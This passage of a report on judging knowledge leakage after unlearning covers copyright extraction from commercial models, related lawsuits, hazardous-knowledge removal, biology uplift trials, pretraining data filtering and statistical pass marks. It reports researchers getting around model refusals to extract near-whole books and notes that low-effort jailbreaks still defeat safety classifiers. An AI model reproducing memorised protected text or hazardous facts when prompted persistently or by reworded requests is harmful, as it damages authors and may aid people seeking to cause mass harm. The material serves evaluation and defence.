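These figures are better evidence of which kinds of copying a safeguard misses than of how often models infringe. People checked a sample of stories and found that about a third of the events reported by the automatic checker weren't there. The prompts also steered the model towards scenes from the books, which were popular enough to have study guides. Chen and colleagues had no model that had never seen the books, so nobody knows how many "copied" events such a model would have invented after the same opening.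 They warn against drawing legal conclusions from the results.

The benchmark also provides little evidence about rewording. Chen and colleagues used three wordings of each prompt to keep one odd phrasing from distorting the result, and reported average leakage, the share of all prompts that produced copying. A novelist would care more about how many passages came out under at least one of the three wordings.

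Later work has found the same pattern in newer models. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover *A Game of Thrones* from GPT-4.1 and got no long near-verbatim passage. But the model used the novel's names and events in new sentences, writing a scene in which the young knight Ser Waymar faces the pale Others and their icy swords while Will looks on. All four commercial models they tested produced thousands of words of this kind. Ahmed and colleagues examined only samples and drew no conclusions about how common this rewording is.

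An evaluator can score verbatim copying automatically, but a human reader with the book at hand still needs to judge whether the story was copied. The reader should check whether the events come in the same order and the characters have the same relationships. A shared name or a single shared event is weak evidence of copying. MUSE's factual recall score is a poor substitute for this reading because it counts a correct answer about the plot as a failure to forget.

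### How much text the models give up

A model can have low average leakage and still recite one novel from beginning to end. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books, but effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. Copyright infringement is judged by comparing a copy with a particular work, so evaluators should report leakage for each book, much as they should report privacy leakage for each person.

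The next table shows how widely two books can differ. It gives the share of each book that falls in passages a model reproduces word for word, with at least a given probability, when prompted with the fifty tokens before them. *Sandman Slim* is by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

| Model and book | Probability of at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
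| Llama 3.1 70B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Pythia 12B, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |

Each column's probability corresponds to a query budget. A passage with a probability of 50% takes two attempts on average to extract, and one with a probability of 1% takes a hundred. A user could therefore extract more than two fifths of *Harry Potter* with an average of two attempts or fewer per passage.

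Recovery also depends on how much of the book the person already has. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. Anybody who can type 800 tokens of a novel, or several hundred words, almost certainly has a copy, so this kind of leak costs the publisher few sales. It is still good evidence that the model contains the book, which some courts consider separately.

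Those models had published parameters and no safeguards. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial products, each with some protection against reciting books. The table gives their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. They counted only long passages that matched the book almost exactly.

| Product | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the run | Did they have to get around a refusal to start? |
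|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 | Yes |

The settings differed between products, so Ahmed and colleagues don't treat the table as a ranking. Most of their attempts on the eleven books still in copyright recovered 10% or less. They also extracted nearly all of *1984* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. As a check, they tried a novel published after all four models had finished training, and none of the products could continue it.

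GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but more persistent attempts brought out further text, so the model held more of the book than the refusal suggested. A request that failed once could also succeed later, so an evaluator who tries a query only once may record a refusal that happened by chance.

A small percentage of a book can also be a lot of text. The 4.0% from GPT-4.1 was about 3,200 words. Grok 3 produced only 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, but that was about 3,700 words because the book is long. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), the US Supreme Court ruled against a magazine that had quoted about 300 words from Gerald Ford's unpublished memoirs, partly because it had taken the most interesting ones. A percentage of the book is therefore a bad pass mark on its own, and an evaluator should also report the number of words and read the leaked text.

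All four companies have since released newer models. By the end of November 2025, Anthropic no longer offered the Claude 3.7 Sonnet series in its app. But when Ahmed and colleagues checked again in December, three months after warning the companies, their procedure still worked on some of the systems.

### Who answers for an unusual prompt

When a model leaks text only after a strange or laborious prompt, there is a question of whether the developer or the person prompting made the copy. This question rarely comes up with deletion requests. Cooper and colleagues argue that the case against a developer is stronger if simple prompts bring out the text. If a plaintiff's lawyer runs thousands of prompts to get one infringing output, they think the lawyer should probably bear some of the responsibility. They add that a book pirate has easier ways to get the text.

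A low probability of leaking per prompt can be excusable in a little-used research model but still serious in a popular chatbot. Cooper and colleagues imagine a million people who each happen to type the beginning of a memorized passage. If the model completes it once in a thousand times, about a thousand people receive a copy without trying hard to get one.

A Munich court has considered prompts most directly. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German authors. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that OpenAI's models had memorized the lyrics and that the chatbot repeated large parts of them word for word in reply to simple queries. On 11 November 2025 the court largely agreed, but it rejected a separate claim that attributing garbled lyrics to the songwriters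 had violated their personality rights.

According to the headnotes of LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the official text of the judgment, a court can establish that a model has memorized a work by comparing the original with the model's output in reply to a simple prompt. Memorization is itself a reproduction under German law, because the model fixes the work in a physical form that can be made perceptible indirectly. PwC's *LG München* adds that the judges found the song lyrics too long and complex for the match to be chance, and thought it irrelevant that the model stores them only as probabilities. Thyagarajan's *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright* reports that output containing a work's original elements can also infringe when it comes in reply to a simple prompt, and that entering such a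 prompt doesn't shift liability from the company to the user.

Under this reasoning, an unusual prompt might let the company blame the user for the output, though the court didn't need to decide that. An unusual prompt wouldn't obviously excuse the copy inside the model. Even if it takes five hundred rewordings to bring out a whole lyric, the lyric is too long to have appeared by chance, so it must have been in the parameters all along. A developer who has to satisfy the Munich court therefore needs to remove the lyric from the model, not just filter the output. Testing with difficult prompts can help find hidden copies as well as estimate what users will see.

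The judgment isn't final, as OpenAI appealed. The European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body, says the EU Court of Justice may clarify some of the same questions in a pending Hungarian case, C-250/25.

In 2026 the Munich court ruled for GEMA again, this time against Suno, a music generator. The case concerned the music of six songs, including "Rasputin", not their lyrics. According to The Decoder's *German court rules AI music generator Suno violated copyrights*, GEMA typed in each song's lyrics, title and style but specified no melody, harmony or rhythm. The court recognized the original songs in the music Suno produced. It called the prompts "simple and open-ended" and held Suno responsible because the company had chosen the training data and built the models. That ruling isn't final either.

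The Decoder doubts that the prompts were simple, since they identified the song and few people would write one like that to create new music. The objection is reasonable if the question is how often ordinary users will encounter the problem. But GEMA never supplied the melody, so it came from the model. A workable test is whether the prompt already contained the output. By that standard, an oddly phrased request for a lyric is still open-ended, and rewording it doesn't make the user responsible for the output. If a prompt includes a verse and asks the model to repeat it, the repetition is not evidence of leakage.

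The High Court in London took a different view in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a week before the first Munich judgment. It held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs, because its parameters don't store them. If that reasoning applies, only the leaked images or text that reach somebody matter, and a developer can satisfy the court by suppressing them. But nobody had shown the judge a model that could reproduce a whole work from a few words, as Llama 3.1 70B can with *Harry Potter*, and it isn't clear that she would have ruled the same way on that model.

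Getty had also sued over particular outputs but dropped the claim during the trial, after Stability blocked the prompts that had produced them. Blocking those prompts may have been a sensible way to end that part of the dispute, but it doesn't show whether reworded prompts would still produce the outputs. This is close to the failure that Ye and colleagues call form-dependent bias.

American courts have looked at leakage mainly as evidence about training. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled on whether training on books is fair use. William Alsup ruled for Anthropic on training, but not on the pirated books it had kept. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta but warned that training would "in many circumstances" not be fair use. Ahmed and colleagues point out that the authors who sued did not bring compelling evidence in either case that the models could output copies of their books.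 Alsup noted that Anthropic had put software between the model and its users to block infringing text. Chhabria noted that even prompts designed to make Meta's models regurgitate their training data had produced no more than about 50 words from any of the authors' books.

In those two cases, the models' resistance to unusual prompts helped the developers. The same logic could hurt developers in a case where an expert extracts whole chapters from a model. The Munich court relied on this difference when it applied US law to Suno's training in America. It rejected the fair-use defence because simple inputs had produced music substantially similar to the originals. Chhabria's figure of 50 words describes the evidence in one case and is not a safe limit. The plaintiffs in that case included Kadrey, whose *Sandman Slim* hardly any model seems to have memorized.

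### The guardrails that Anthropic and the music publishers agreed

The closest thing to an agreed standard for suppression comes from a lawsuit against Anthropic. In 2023, Universal Music Group, Concord and ABKCO accused the company of infringing the lyrics to hundreds of songs, both by training Claude on them and through Claude's answers. The two sides settled part of the dispute in January 2025. According to Engadget's *Anthropic might get to use Universal Music Group's lyrics after all*, Anthropic agreed to keep its existing guardrails against reproducing, displaying or distributing the publishers' material. If the publishers raise a concern, Anthropic must respond promptly in writing and explain how it will deal with the problem or why it won't.

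The agreement requires that protection not get worse than it was and sets out a procedure for complaints about whatever gets through. It sets no leakage rate and, in that account, no list of prompts. If a reworded prompt brought out a lyric, the publishers could complain, but the leak wouldn't automatically be a breach, and Anthropic could answer that the prompt was too contrived to deserve a fix. The publishers would have to find the leaks themselves.

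An evaluator could make such an agreement much easier to check. The parties could choose a few hundred lyrics and write ordinary, indirect and deliberately awkward requests for each one. They would run these requests on the day of the agreement and again whenever the company changes the model or its filters. The company would fail if more lyrics came out than before, or if a lyric it had promised to block came out under new wording. The filters can also block legitimate requests.

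The agreement didn't settle whether Anthropic may train on the lyrics. In March 2025 Judge Eumi Lee refused to order the company to stop, because the publishers' request was too broad and they hadn't shown irreparable harm. A year later they asked her to rule that Anthropic had infringed 499 songs through training and outputs, and that neither was fair use (PayAuthors, *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics*, 2026). Anthropic replied that the person who prompts Claude is the direct infringer, and that the publishers' own agents had prompted many of the outputs in question (PayAuthors, *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers*, 2026). It also said it had strengthened its guardrails.

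That argument is nearly the opposite of the Munich court's view. If Judge Lee accepted it fully, even a leak under a plain request would be the user's doing, and paraphrase leakage would matter only for other claims. If she accepted it only for contrived requests, the evaluator would have to sort prompts by how contrived they are, most simply by comparing them with what real users type. Requests for the lyrics to a named song are common. A leak under a request that only a lawyer or researcher would think of is weaker evidence of harm to the publishers, though it may still show what the model retains.

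Two hearings in October 2026 didn't settle the matter. At the first, on 21 October, the publishers' lawyer said Claude had received nearly 120,000 requests for "synthetic" lyrics in six months, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, music publishers square off on 'fair use' defence*. Judge Lee questioned whether Claude's ability to write lyrics threatens the market for the publishers' songs. Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reports that she thought "mash-up" lyrics, which presumably blend existing songs, might be fair use. At the second, on 30 October, she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of output at issue (Atkins, 2026, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*).

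A single leakage rate that mixes whole lyrics, blended lyrics and new songs in a familiar style would be no use for her complaint. The whole lyrics are the clearest failures, and she seems willing to excuse at least some of the blended ones. Evaluators should count each category separately and keep the outputs, so that someone can recount them when a court decides what infringes.

No decision on fair use seems to have followed by mid-November. On 4 November a California federal judge dismissed music publishers' claims against Anthropic and its chief executive over more than 20,000 songs, but allowed the publishers to amend their complaint (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*).

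On 23 October 2026 the owners of 274 songs that Elvis Presley recorded filed a newer lawsuit, against Anthropic. Fox Rothschild's *All Shook Up* (2026) explains that they want the court to order the destruction of unauthorized copies, including any in Claude's parameters. Anthropic disputes the claims. If a court granted such an order, no guardrail could satisfy it, and a test with reworded prompts couldn't show that the developer had complied. The developer would need evidence about how it trained the model.

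## Judging leakage after removal of hazardous knowledge

Most people who ask a model about hazardous subjects are students, doctors and researchers. The test of unlearning such knowledge is whether the model still gives useful help to the rare person who means harm.

That person changes how an evaluator should count leaks. Rewording a question takes him a few seconds, or no time if a program writes the variations. He can ignore refusals and useless replies and stop as soon as he gets a useful answer. Suppose a model reveals a crucial step in reply to 0.5% of reworded questions. Its average leakage looks excellent, but he has a 92% chance of getting the step within 500 independent attempts, by the formula for repeated attempts in the measurement section.

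Worst-case leakage is therefore the better measure, though tests will usually underestimate it. An evaluator may try fifteen rewordings of each question, while a determined attacker can try hundreds and learn from the failures. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) attacked their own models in many ways and still warn that such tests give only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour.

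The usual test for removal of hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions about topics that are close to weapons but harmless in themselves. The format makes leakage hard to judge because a model can seem to remember an answer when it is only guessing from the options. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest of the four options gets 46% of the biology questions right, against 25% for random guessing. To correct for this, they dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a second version in which the model never saw the options side by side.

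Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027) studied twelve unlearning methods in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* and concluded that multiple-choice scores often overstate success because they don't measure what a model writes when it answers freely. Ye and colleagues found the reverse with models trained to refuse, which did far better on multiple-choice items than on plain questions. An evaluator should use both formats and, after correcting for guessing, count a fact as recovered if either one elicits it.

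A very aggressive test can also fail a model that has unlearned the material. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that some tests give a model so much information that they may teach it the material again. Running the same test on a model never trained on the material would reveal this, just as it reveals hints in rewordings. Ordinary rewordings carry little new information, so this problem mostly affects more elaborate attacks.

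### What a recovered fact adds

Worst-case leakage still treats every recovered fact alike. The opposing argument is that harm comes from uplift, which one can write as

uplift = Pr[he succeeds with the model] − Pr[he succeeds without it].

Someone "without it" still has search engines, textbooks and any other model he can download, so recovering an easily found fact adds little.

Even a fact that is hard to find may be useless to someone who can't do the laboratory work. His chance of success is q × s, where q is the chance that he collects all the knowledge he needs and s is the chance that he can then carry out the work. If leaks raise q from 50% to 100% but s is only 2%, his chance of success rises from 1% to 2%, so he will still almost certainly fail. But if a thousand such people try, the leaks add about ten successes, which could be a disaster if each one can kill many people.

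A model can also raise s by explaining why an experiment failed or what to try next. Reworded questions about the forget set won't detect this kind of help, because it isn't a fact in that set. A model could therefore pass a leakage test and still provide uplift.

Repeated attempts to get hazardous knowledge from a model help only someone who can recognise the right answer. A trained chemist can, but probably needs the model less than a beginner does. A beginner may pick a wrong answer and waste a month on it.

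The two arguments are compatible. A person's persistence affects the chance that he recovers something, and uplift affects how much the recovery matters. An evaluator can apply the worst-case measure to the facts that would give real help, and worry much less about the rest. Those facts are hard to identify, because a list of them is itself dangerous and few people are qualified to write one.

### A trial with 153 novices

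The best public evidence on how much language models help people in a real laboratory comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen requests.

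The participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a virus that isn't known to cause disease. Three of the tasks formed the core sequence, which four of the 77 people with models completed (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

That gap could easily be due to chance. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

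The models seemed to help with parts of the work. Of the people with models, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, against 55.3% of the others, and they finished about six days sooner. More of them reached 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model, which estimated that access to the models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the evidence suggests a modest benefit but doesn't establish one.

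The models gave participants good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. Participants who used the models made their first requests for materials sooner than those who didn't, but asked for the right ones about as often. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. This is some evidence that beginners can't easily pick out the right answer.

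The trial's participants used models that had not unlearned the relevant biology, and they gained little that the trial could detect. Whatever the same models still leaked after unlearning would probably have helped these participants no more than that, which gives a rough upper limit for judging an unlearned model.

The ceiling doesn't apply to stronger models or more skilled users. Participants struggled partly because the models got DNA sequences wrong, and Hong and colleagues note that newer systems built for biology make far fewer such mistakes. Participants also had only four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access to a model never uploaded an image to it. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

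The trial was also too small for the low success rates it found. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% without models and 40% with them. Because so few people in either group finished, the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, so it doesn't show how likely a novice is to complete a real project.

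Other evidence suggests much larger gains on the parts of the work that people do at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without models on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, some lasting up to 13 hours. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting everything the models could provide, and a more skilled questioner would presumably get more.

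The two results are consistent if models now supply much of the knowledge but little of the manual skill. In that case, a leak would matter most to someone who has laboratory training but lacks a specific piece of knowledge. Neither experiment tested such people.

### Thresholds that measure help

AI developers also define their danger levels by uplift. In 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, which commits the company to introducing stricter safeguards if a model's abilities pass a certain level, such as being able to help create dangerous weapons. The policy's levels for chemical and biological weapons are CB-1 and CB-2.

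Under the definition in *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the policy, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use previously developed weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns novel weapons.

Anthropic reports its judgments in system cards, which describe the testing of each new model. In the Claude Opus 5 card, Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, Anthropic judges that the model gives limited uplift to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons, but says it is uncertain. Anthropic also placed Mythos 5 below CB-2, but with less confidence than for earlier models because it thought the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups.

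OpenAI's "High" level similarly depends on whether a model gives meaningfully better help to someone with basic training. O'Brien and colleagues report that Google DeepMind also has a critical level for harmful uplift to novices.

None of these definitions refers to the share of questions a model answers. If a developer unlearns hazardous knowledge to bring a model below CB-1, a low leakage rate is evidence of success only to the extent that the forget set contains the knowledge that a person with a science degree lacks.

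CB-2 is harder to address with unlearning. By definition, no document describes how to make a novel weapon, so there is nothing specific to put in a forget set. A model at that level would have to combine ordinary science in new ways, and a developer couldn't remove all of that science without making the model useless to biologists.

Evaluators can borrow a rule of thumb from the companies, which have taken precautions when they were unsure how dangerous a model was. In 2025 Anthropic activated stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" significant help to people with basic scientific training. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology and chemistry as a precaution. An evaluator who can't tell whether a leaked answer would help anyone could likewise count it as a failure until an expert has looked at it.

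However, the thresholds are hard to apply consistently. "Significantly" is not quantified, and each company judges its own models. The wording also changes. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that CB-2 once described help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, but now requires a model that can replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but the newer wording seems to describe a more capable model.

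### Closed services and open weights

The number of rewordings someone can try depends on where the model runs. In a closed service, the model runs on the company's computers, so the company can screen questions and answers and limit or shut down accounts that keep returning to one topic. The model in the earlier example gives away a step in reply to 0.5% of rewordings. If the company blocks an account after ten suspicious questions, each account gives the questioner about a 5% chance of success. Five accounts would give him about 22%, compared with 92% for 500 attempts.

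This assumes that the company notices the questions. A rewording that gets past the unlearning may get past the monitor too, and unflagged questions don't count towards the limit. An evaluator should therefore run the same rewordings through the whole service and record how many it flags and how soon it cuts off the account.

Current safeguards may not be strict enough to set a firm limit. In Zhang's experiment, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could have dangerous uses, despite the safeguards. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that low-effort jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) still defeat classifiers on closed services. O'Brien and colleagues think classifiers can greatly reduce the success rate of such prompts but are unlikely to stop all of them.

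A closed service could do without unlearning. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes leaving hazardous text in the training data and labelling it with a special marker that only the company running the service controls. This is meant to preserve the legitimate science that unlearning tends to damage. But the model still contains the hazardous knowledge, so its safety depends entirely on the service around it.

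Anyone can download a model with open weights and run it on their own machine, where nobody counts or reads the questions. A script can ask thousands of questions overnight, so an evaluator should assume unlimited queries. If someone discovers a new leak later, the developer can't fix the copies that people already have.

Further training can also restore knowledge that unlearning has suppressed, so passing a test with reworded questions is necessary but not sufficient for a model with open weights.

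The same unlearned model might pass if offered as a closed service and fail if released for download. A leak sometimes adds no uplift because people can already download another model with the same knowledge, and an evaluator should check whether this is the case. But it is a poor general excuse, because every developer after the first could use it, and the standard would fall to that of the most careless release. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues estimated that open models were only six to twelve months behind closed ones, so developers are likely to be able to use this excuse soon.

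### Filtering the data before training

A developer can also try to prevent a model from learning hazardous knowledge by filtering the relevant text out of the training data. If the filter catches everything, the result is a model that was never trained on that text, which unlearning can only approximate. Nobody can be sure that the filter has caught everything, because hazardous knowledge has no clear boundary.

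For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering the training data. A program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspect words. The stricter filter deleted all of them, about 8% of the main training data. In the milder version, a small language model reviewed some of the flagged documents and kept those it judged harmless. The review used less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

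The filtered models scored no better than chance on WMDP biology questions when they couldn't compare the answer options, and about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on related text, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues added after training did.

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information supplied in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models could answer correctly. They argue that this gives little extra help to someone who could have found and read the passage himself. That seems right for a single fact, but less convincing for a scientific paper he couldn't follow without help. A test with reworded questions would miss this kind of help. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts the model's processing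 of harmful text, did prevent such answers, so they recommend combining it with filtering, though no combination they tried withstood every attack.

Rathi and Radford filtered tokens from training data instead of whole documents, since a harmless article may contain one harmful sentence. They used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge because small models know too little about real hazards to test. In their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, token filtering reduced medical ability to about that of an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power, while document filtering reduced it to that of one trained with about 1/30. Both methods worked better as the models grew.

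Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, go further, also with medicine. They filter the documents, then use some of the deleted ones once every 50 training steps to push the model away from medical text by gradient ascent. The table gives results for their largest model, which has about a billion parameters. The middle columns show how much further training on medical text each model needed to predict such text as well as a model trained on everything. The last column gives the increase in loss on answers about biology, the nearest subject they wanted to keep.

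| Safeguard | Further training needed | Compared with filtering documents | Damage to biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million tokens | 1 times | 0.44 |
| Filtering tokens | 0.23 million | 2.2 times | 1.01 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning with RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 times | 1.13 |
| Filtering documents, with gradient ascent during training | 2.09 million | 20.4 times | 0.59 |

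Unlearning after training added very little resistance to restoring the knowledge and did the most damage to biology. Gradient ascent during training added a great deal of resistance, and its advantage over filtering alone grew from 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest. But restoring the knowledge still took only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the model's original training tokens.

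Filtering alone looks far weaker here than in O'Brien and colleagues' tests, where 300 million tokens of further training weren't enough to undo it. The experiments used different subjects, filters and model sizes. They also measured recovery differently, and a model can probably learn to predict medical text long before it can answer hard questions on a narrow topic. The two figures therefore don't contradict each other, but calling a model "resistant to further training" means little unless the developer states what counted as recovery.

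Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), some of them at the UK AI Security Institute, reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They tested models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data weakened the models on viruses and hardly affected them on anything else, but restoring the lost ability in the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, cost about $80 in computing time. The loss was also uneven. One family of viruses accounted for most of it, while for some other families the models could predict the effects of mutations almost as well as without the filtering.

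Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable text to train on. O'Brien and colleagues accept that their models' resistance isn't large in absolute terms, but argue that getting the text may be the real obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and they are only a harmless substitute for hazardous material. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, filtering mainly stops people who lack the expertise to assemble such text, and a leaky model would also help those people most. Filtering would do much less to stop a group with its own specialists.

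## Setting a pass mark for each goal

An evaluator should write the pass mark down before running the test. Someone who has already seen a leakage rate of 4% can easily decide that 5% is a reasonable limit. None of the legal tests or company thresholds described so far contains a leakage rate, so the evaluator has to choose one and defend it.

Each decision depends on the ones before it, so the order matters:

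1. Name the goal and the person asking. "Stop a patient's employer from learning her diagnosis" gives an evaluator something to test. "Remove sensitive data" doesn't.
2. Choose the reference. For a deletion request, this is normally the never-trained model or the best available substitute. For a copyright complaint, it is the protected text. For hazardous knowledge, it is a limit on harm, because nobody can say exactly which documents the never-trained model would have gone without.
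3. Fix the query budget for that person. Five questions might be right for an acquaintance and 500 for a stalker. Somebody who has downloaded the model has no limit.
4. Fix the unit to count, which can be a fact, a passage or a completed task.
5. Set the tolerated level of leakage and the tolerated damage to the retain set.
6. Test the system in the form that people will use, with rewordings that the developer didn't use for unlearning.
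7. Report these choices with the results, and give the number of leaks for each fact as well as the total.

Evaluators often go straight to testing and count queries, because that is what the software reports. This gives an average leak rate, which is the wrong measure if the goal is to stop a stalker, who may need only one leaked answer.

The right unit for measuring leakage depends on the goal. Counting facts suits a deletion request, because a single leaked fact can hurt the person. Counting passages suits a copyright complaint, because a court compares texts. For hazardous material, the unit should be the completed task, because a would-be poisoner needs to finish one. If he already knows nine of the ten steps, a model that reveals those nine helps him less than one that reveals only the tenth.

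For a deletion request, a sensible pass mark is that the model reveals no more about any single person than a model never trained on the data. For a copyright complaint, it is that the model produces no long verbatim passage unless the prompt already contained it, with a person also reading the other answers. For hazardous knowledge, it is that the model leaks no fact that experts think would give real help, with some tolerance for other facts. These levels are judgments, and they apply within the query budget.

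### One result judged three ways

In a hypothetical test, an evaluator asks an unlearned model about 200 facts, with 20 rewordings of each, for a total of 4,000 queries. The model answers 160 queries correctly (4%), and those answers reveal 30 of the facts (15%). A model never trained on the material reveals 10 facts in reply to the same queries. Eight of the 160 correct answers repeat long passages of the source word for word, and the other 152 use different words.

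Now suppose that three developers all got these numbers. One had unlearned patients' records, another a novel, and the third some material about toxins.

| Goal | What counts as leakage | Amount | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting personal data | Facts that the never-trained model doesn't reveal | 20 facts (10%) | Fail |
| Stopping copies of protected text | Long verbatim answers | 8 answers (0.2% of queries) | Fail, unless a reader finds that the words aren't the novelist's or that the prompts supplied them |
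| Denying hazardous knowledge | Every fact that the model reveals, followed by a test of uplift | 30 facts (15%) | Fail, until experts show that none of the 30 would give real help |

The figure of 20 for the patients' records assumes that the 10 facts the never-trained model revealed are all among the 30 the unlearned model revealed. If the never-trained model had guessed 10 other facts, all 30 would be excess, so the evaluator should compare the two models fact by fact. Counting a fact as revealed after one leak can also hide a difference between the models. If the unlearned model gives a diagnosis in reply to 18 of 20 rewordings and the never-trained model gives it in reply to one, both count as having revealed it, even though the record is still affecting the unlearned model.

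It also matters whose facts leak. Twenty excess facts spread across twenty patients give each of them grounds for complaint, but if all twenty concern one patient, the developer has almost completely failed to protect her, though it may have protected everyone else well.

For the novel, a percentage of queries would make the result look like a pass, because 0.2% is so small. The evaluator has to read the eight answers, which might be eight copies of one Bible verse that the novelist quotes or eight pages of her best chapter. Most of the other 152 answers are probably harmless statements about the plot, but a reader should check whether any retells a scene closely enough to count as copying.

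For the toxins, the evaluator doesn't subtract the never-trained model's 10 facts, because a poisoner could use them wherever the model learned them. Instead, the uplift test excludes facts that are easy to find elsewhere. If experts find that 28 of the facts are in any undergraduate textbook and two aren't, the model fails because of those two.

### Why the average misleads

The earlier formula for repeated attempts gives a 56% chance of recovering a given fact within 20 independent tries at a success rate of 4% per query, so about 112 of the 200 facts should be recovered. The evaluator recovered 30, because the leaks were concentrated in a few facts. Queries about those 30 facts produced 160 correct answers in 600 tries, a rate of about 27%, and queries about the other 170 produced none in 3,400.

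The 4% average greatly understates the risk for the people the 30 leaky facts are about and overstates it for everyone else. If one of those facts leaks at the 27% rate, someone who wants it has roughly a 79% chance of getting it within five questions. Someone who wants one of the other 170 may never get it.

Peleg and colleagues report a real example of this. They made Llama 3.2 3B unlearn four topics in sequence: the *Challenger* disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness and Britney Spears's conservatorship. With their method, JensUn++, worst-case leakage averaged 3% across the four topics. All of it came from the Spears topic, where the model still revealed 3 of 25 facts, or 12%. A pass mark of 5% on the average would have passed this model, even though it leaked facts about one of the two people whose private lives the test covered.

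### What a clean test proves

Suppose the developer repairs the model, and a new test of 4,000 queries recovers nothing. The true leakage rate could still be above zero. If it is p, and the queries are independent, the chance of seeing no leaks is (1 − p)^4000. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the test can't rule out with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/4000) ≈ 0.075%.

A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of queries. The evaluator can say that fewer than about one query in 1,300 leaks.

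That is a strong result against an acquaintance and a weak one against a stalker. At a rate of 0.075%, someone who makes 500 independent attempts has a 31% chance of success. An evaluator can work backwards from the budget instead. To keep the chance of success within k attempts below a tolerated level T, the rate has to satisfy

p ≤ 1 − (1 − T)^(1/k).

If T is 1%, the leak rate can be at most 0.2% for five attempts, and confirming that takes about 1,500 queries with no leaks. For 500 attempts, the rate can be at most 0.002%, which takes about 150,000 such queries to confirm. A script can run that many, though writing enough different rewordings would be hard.

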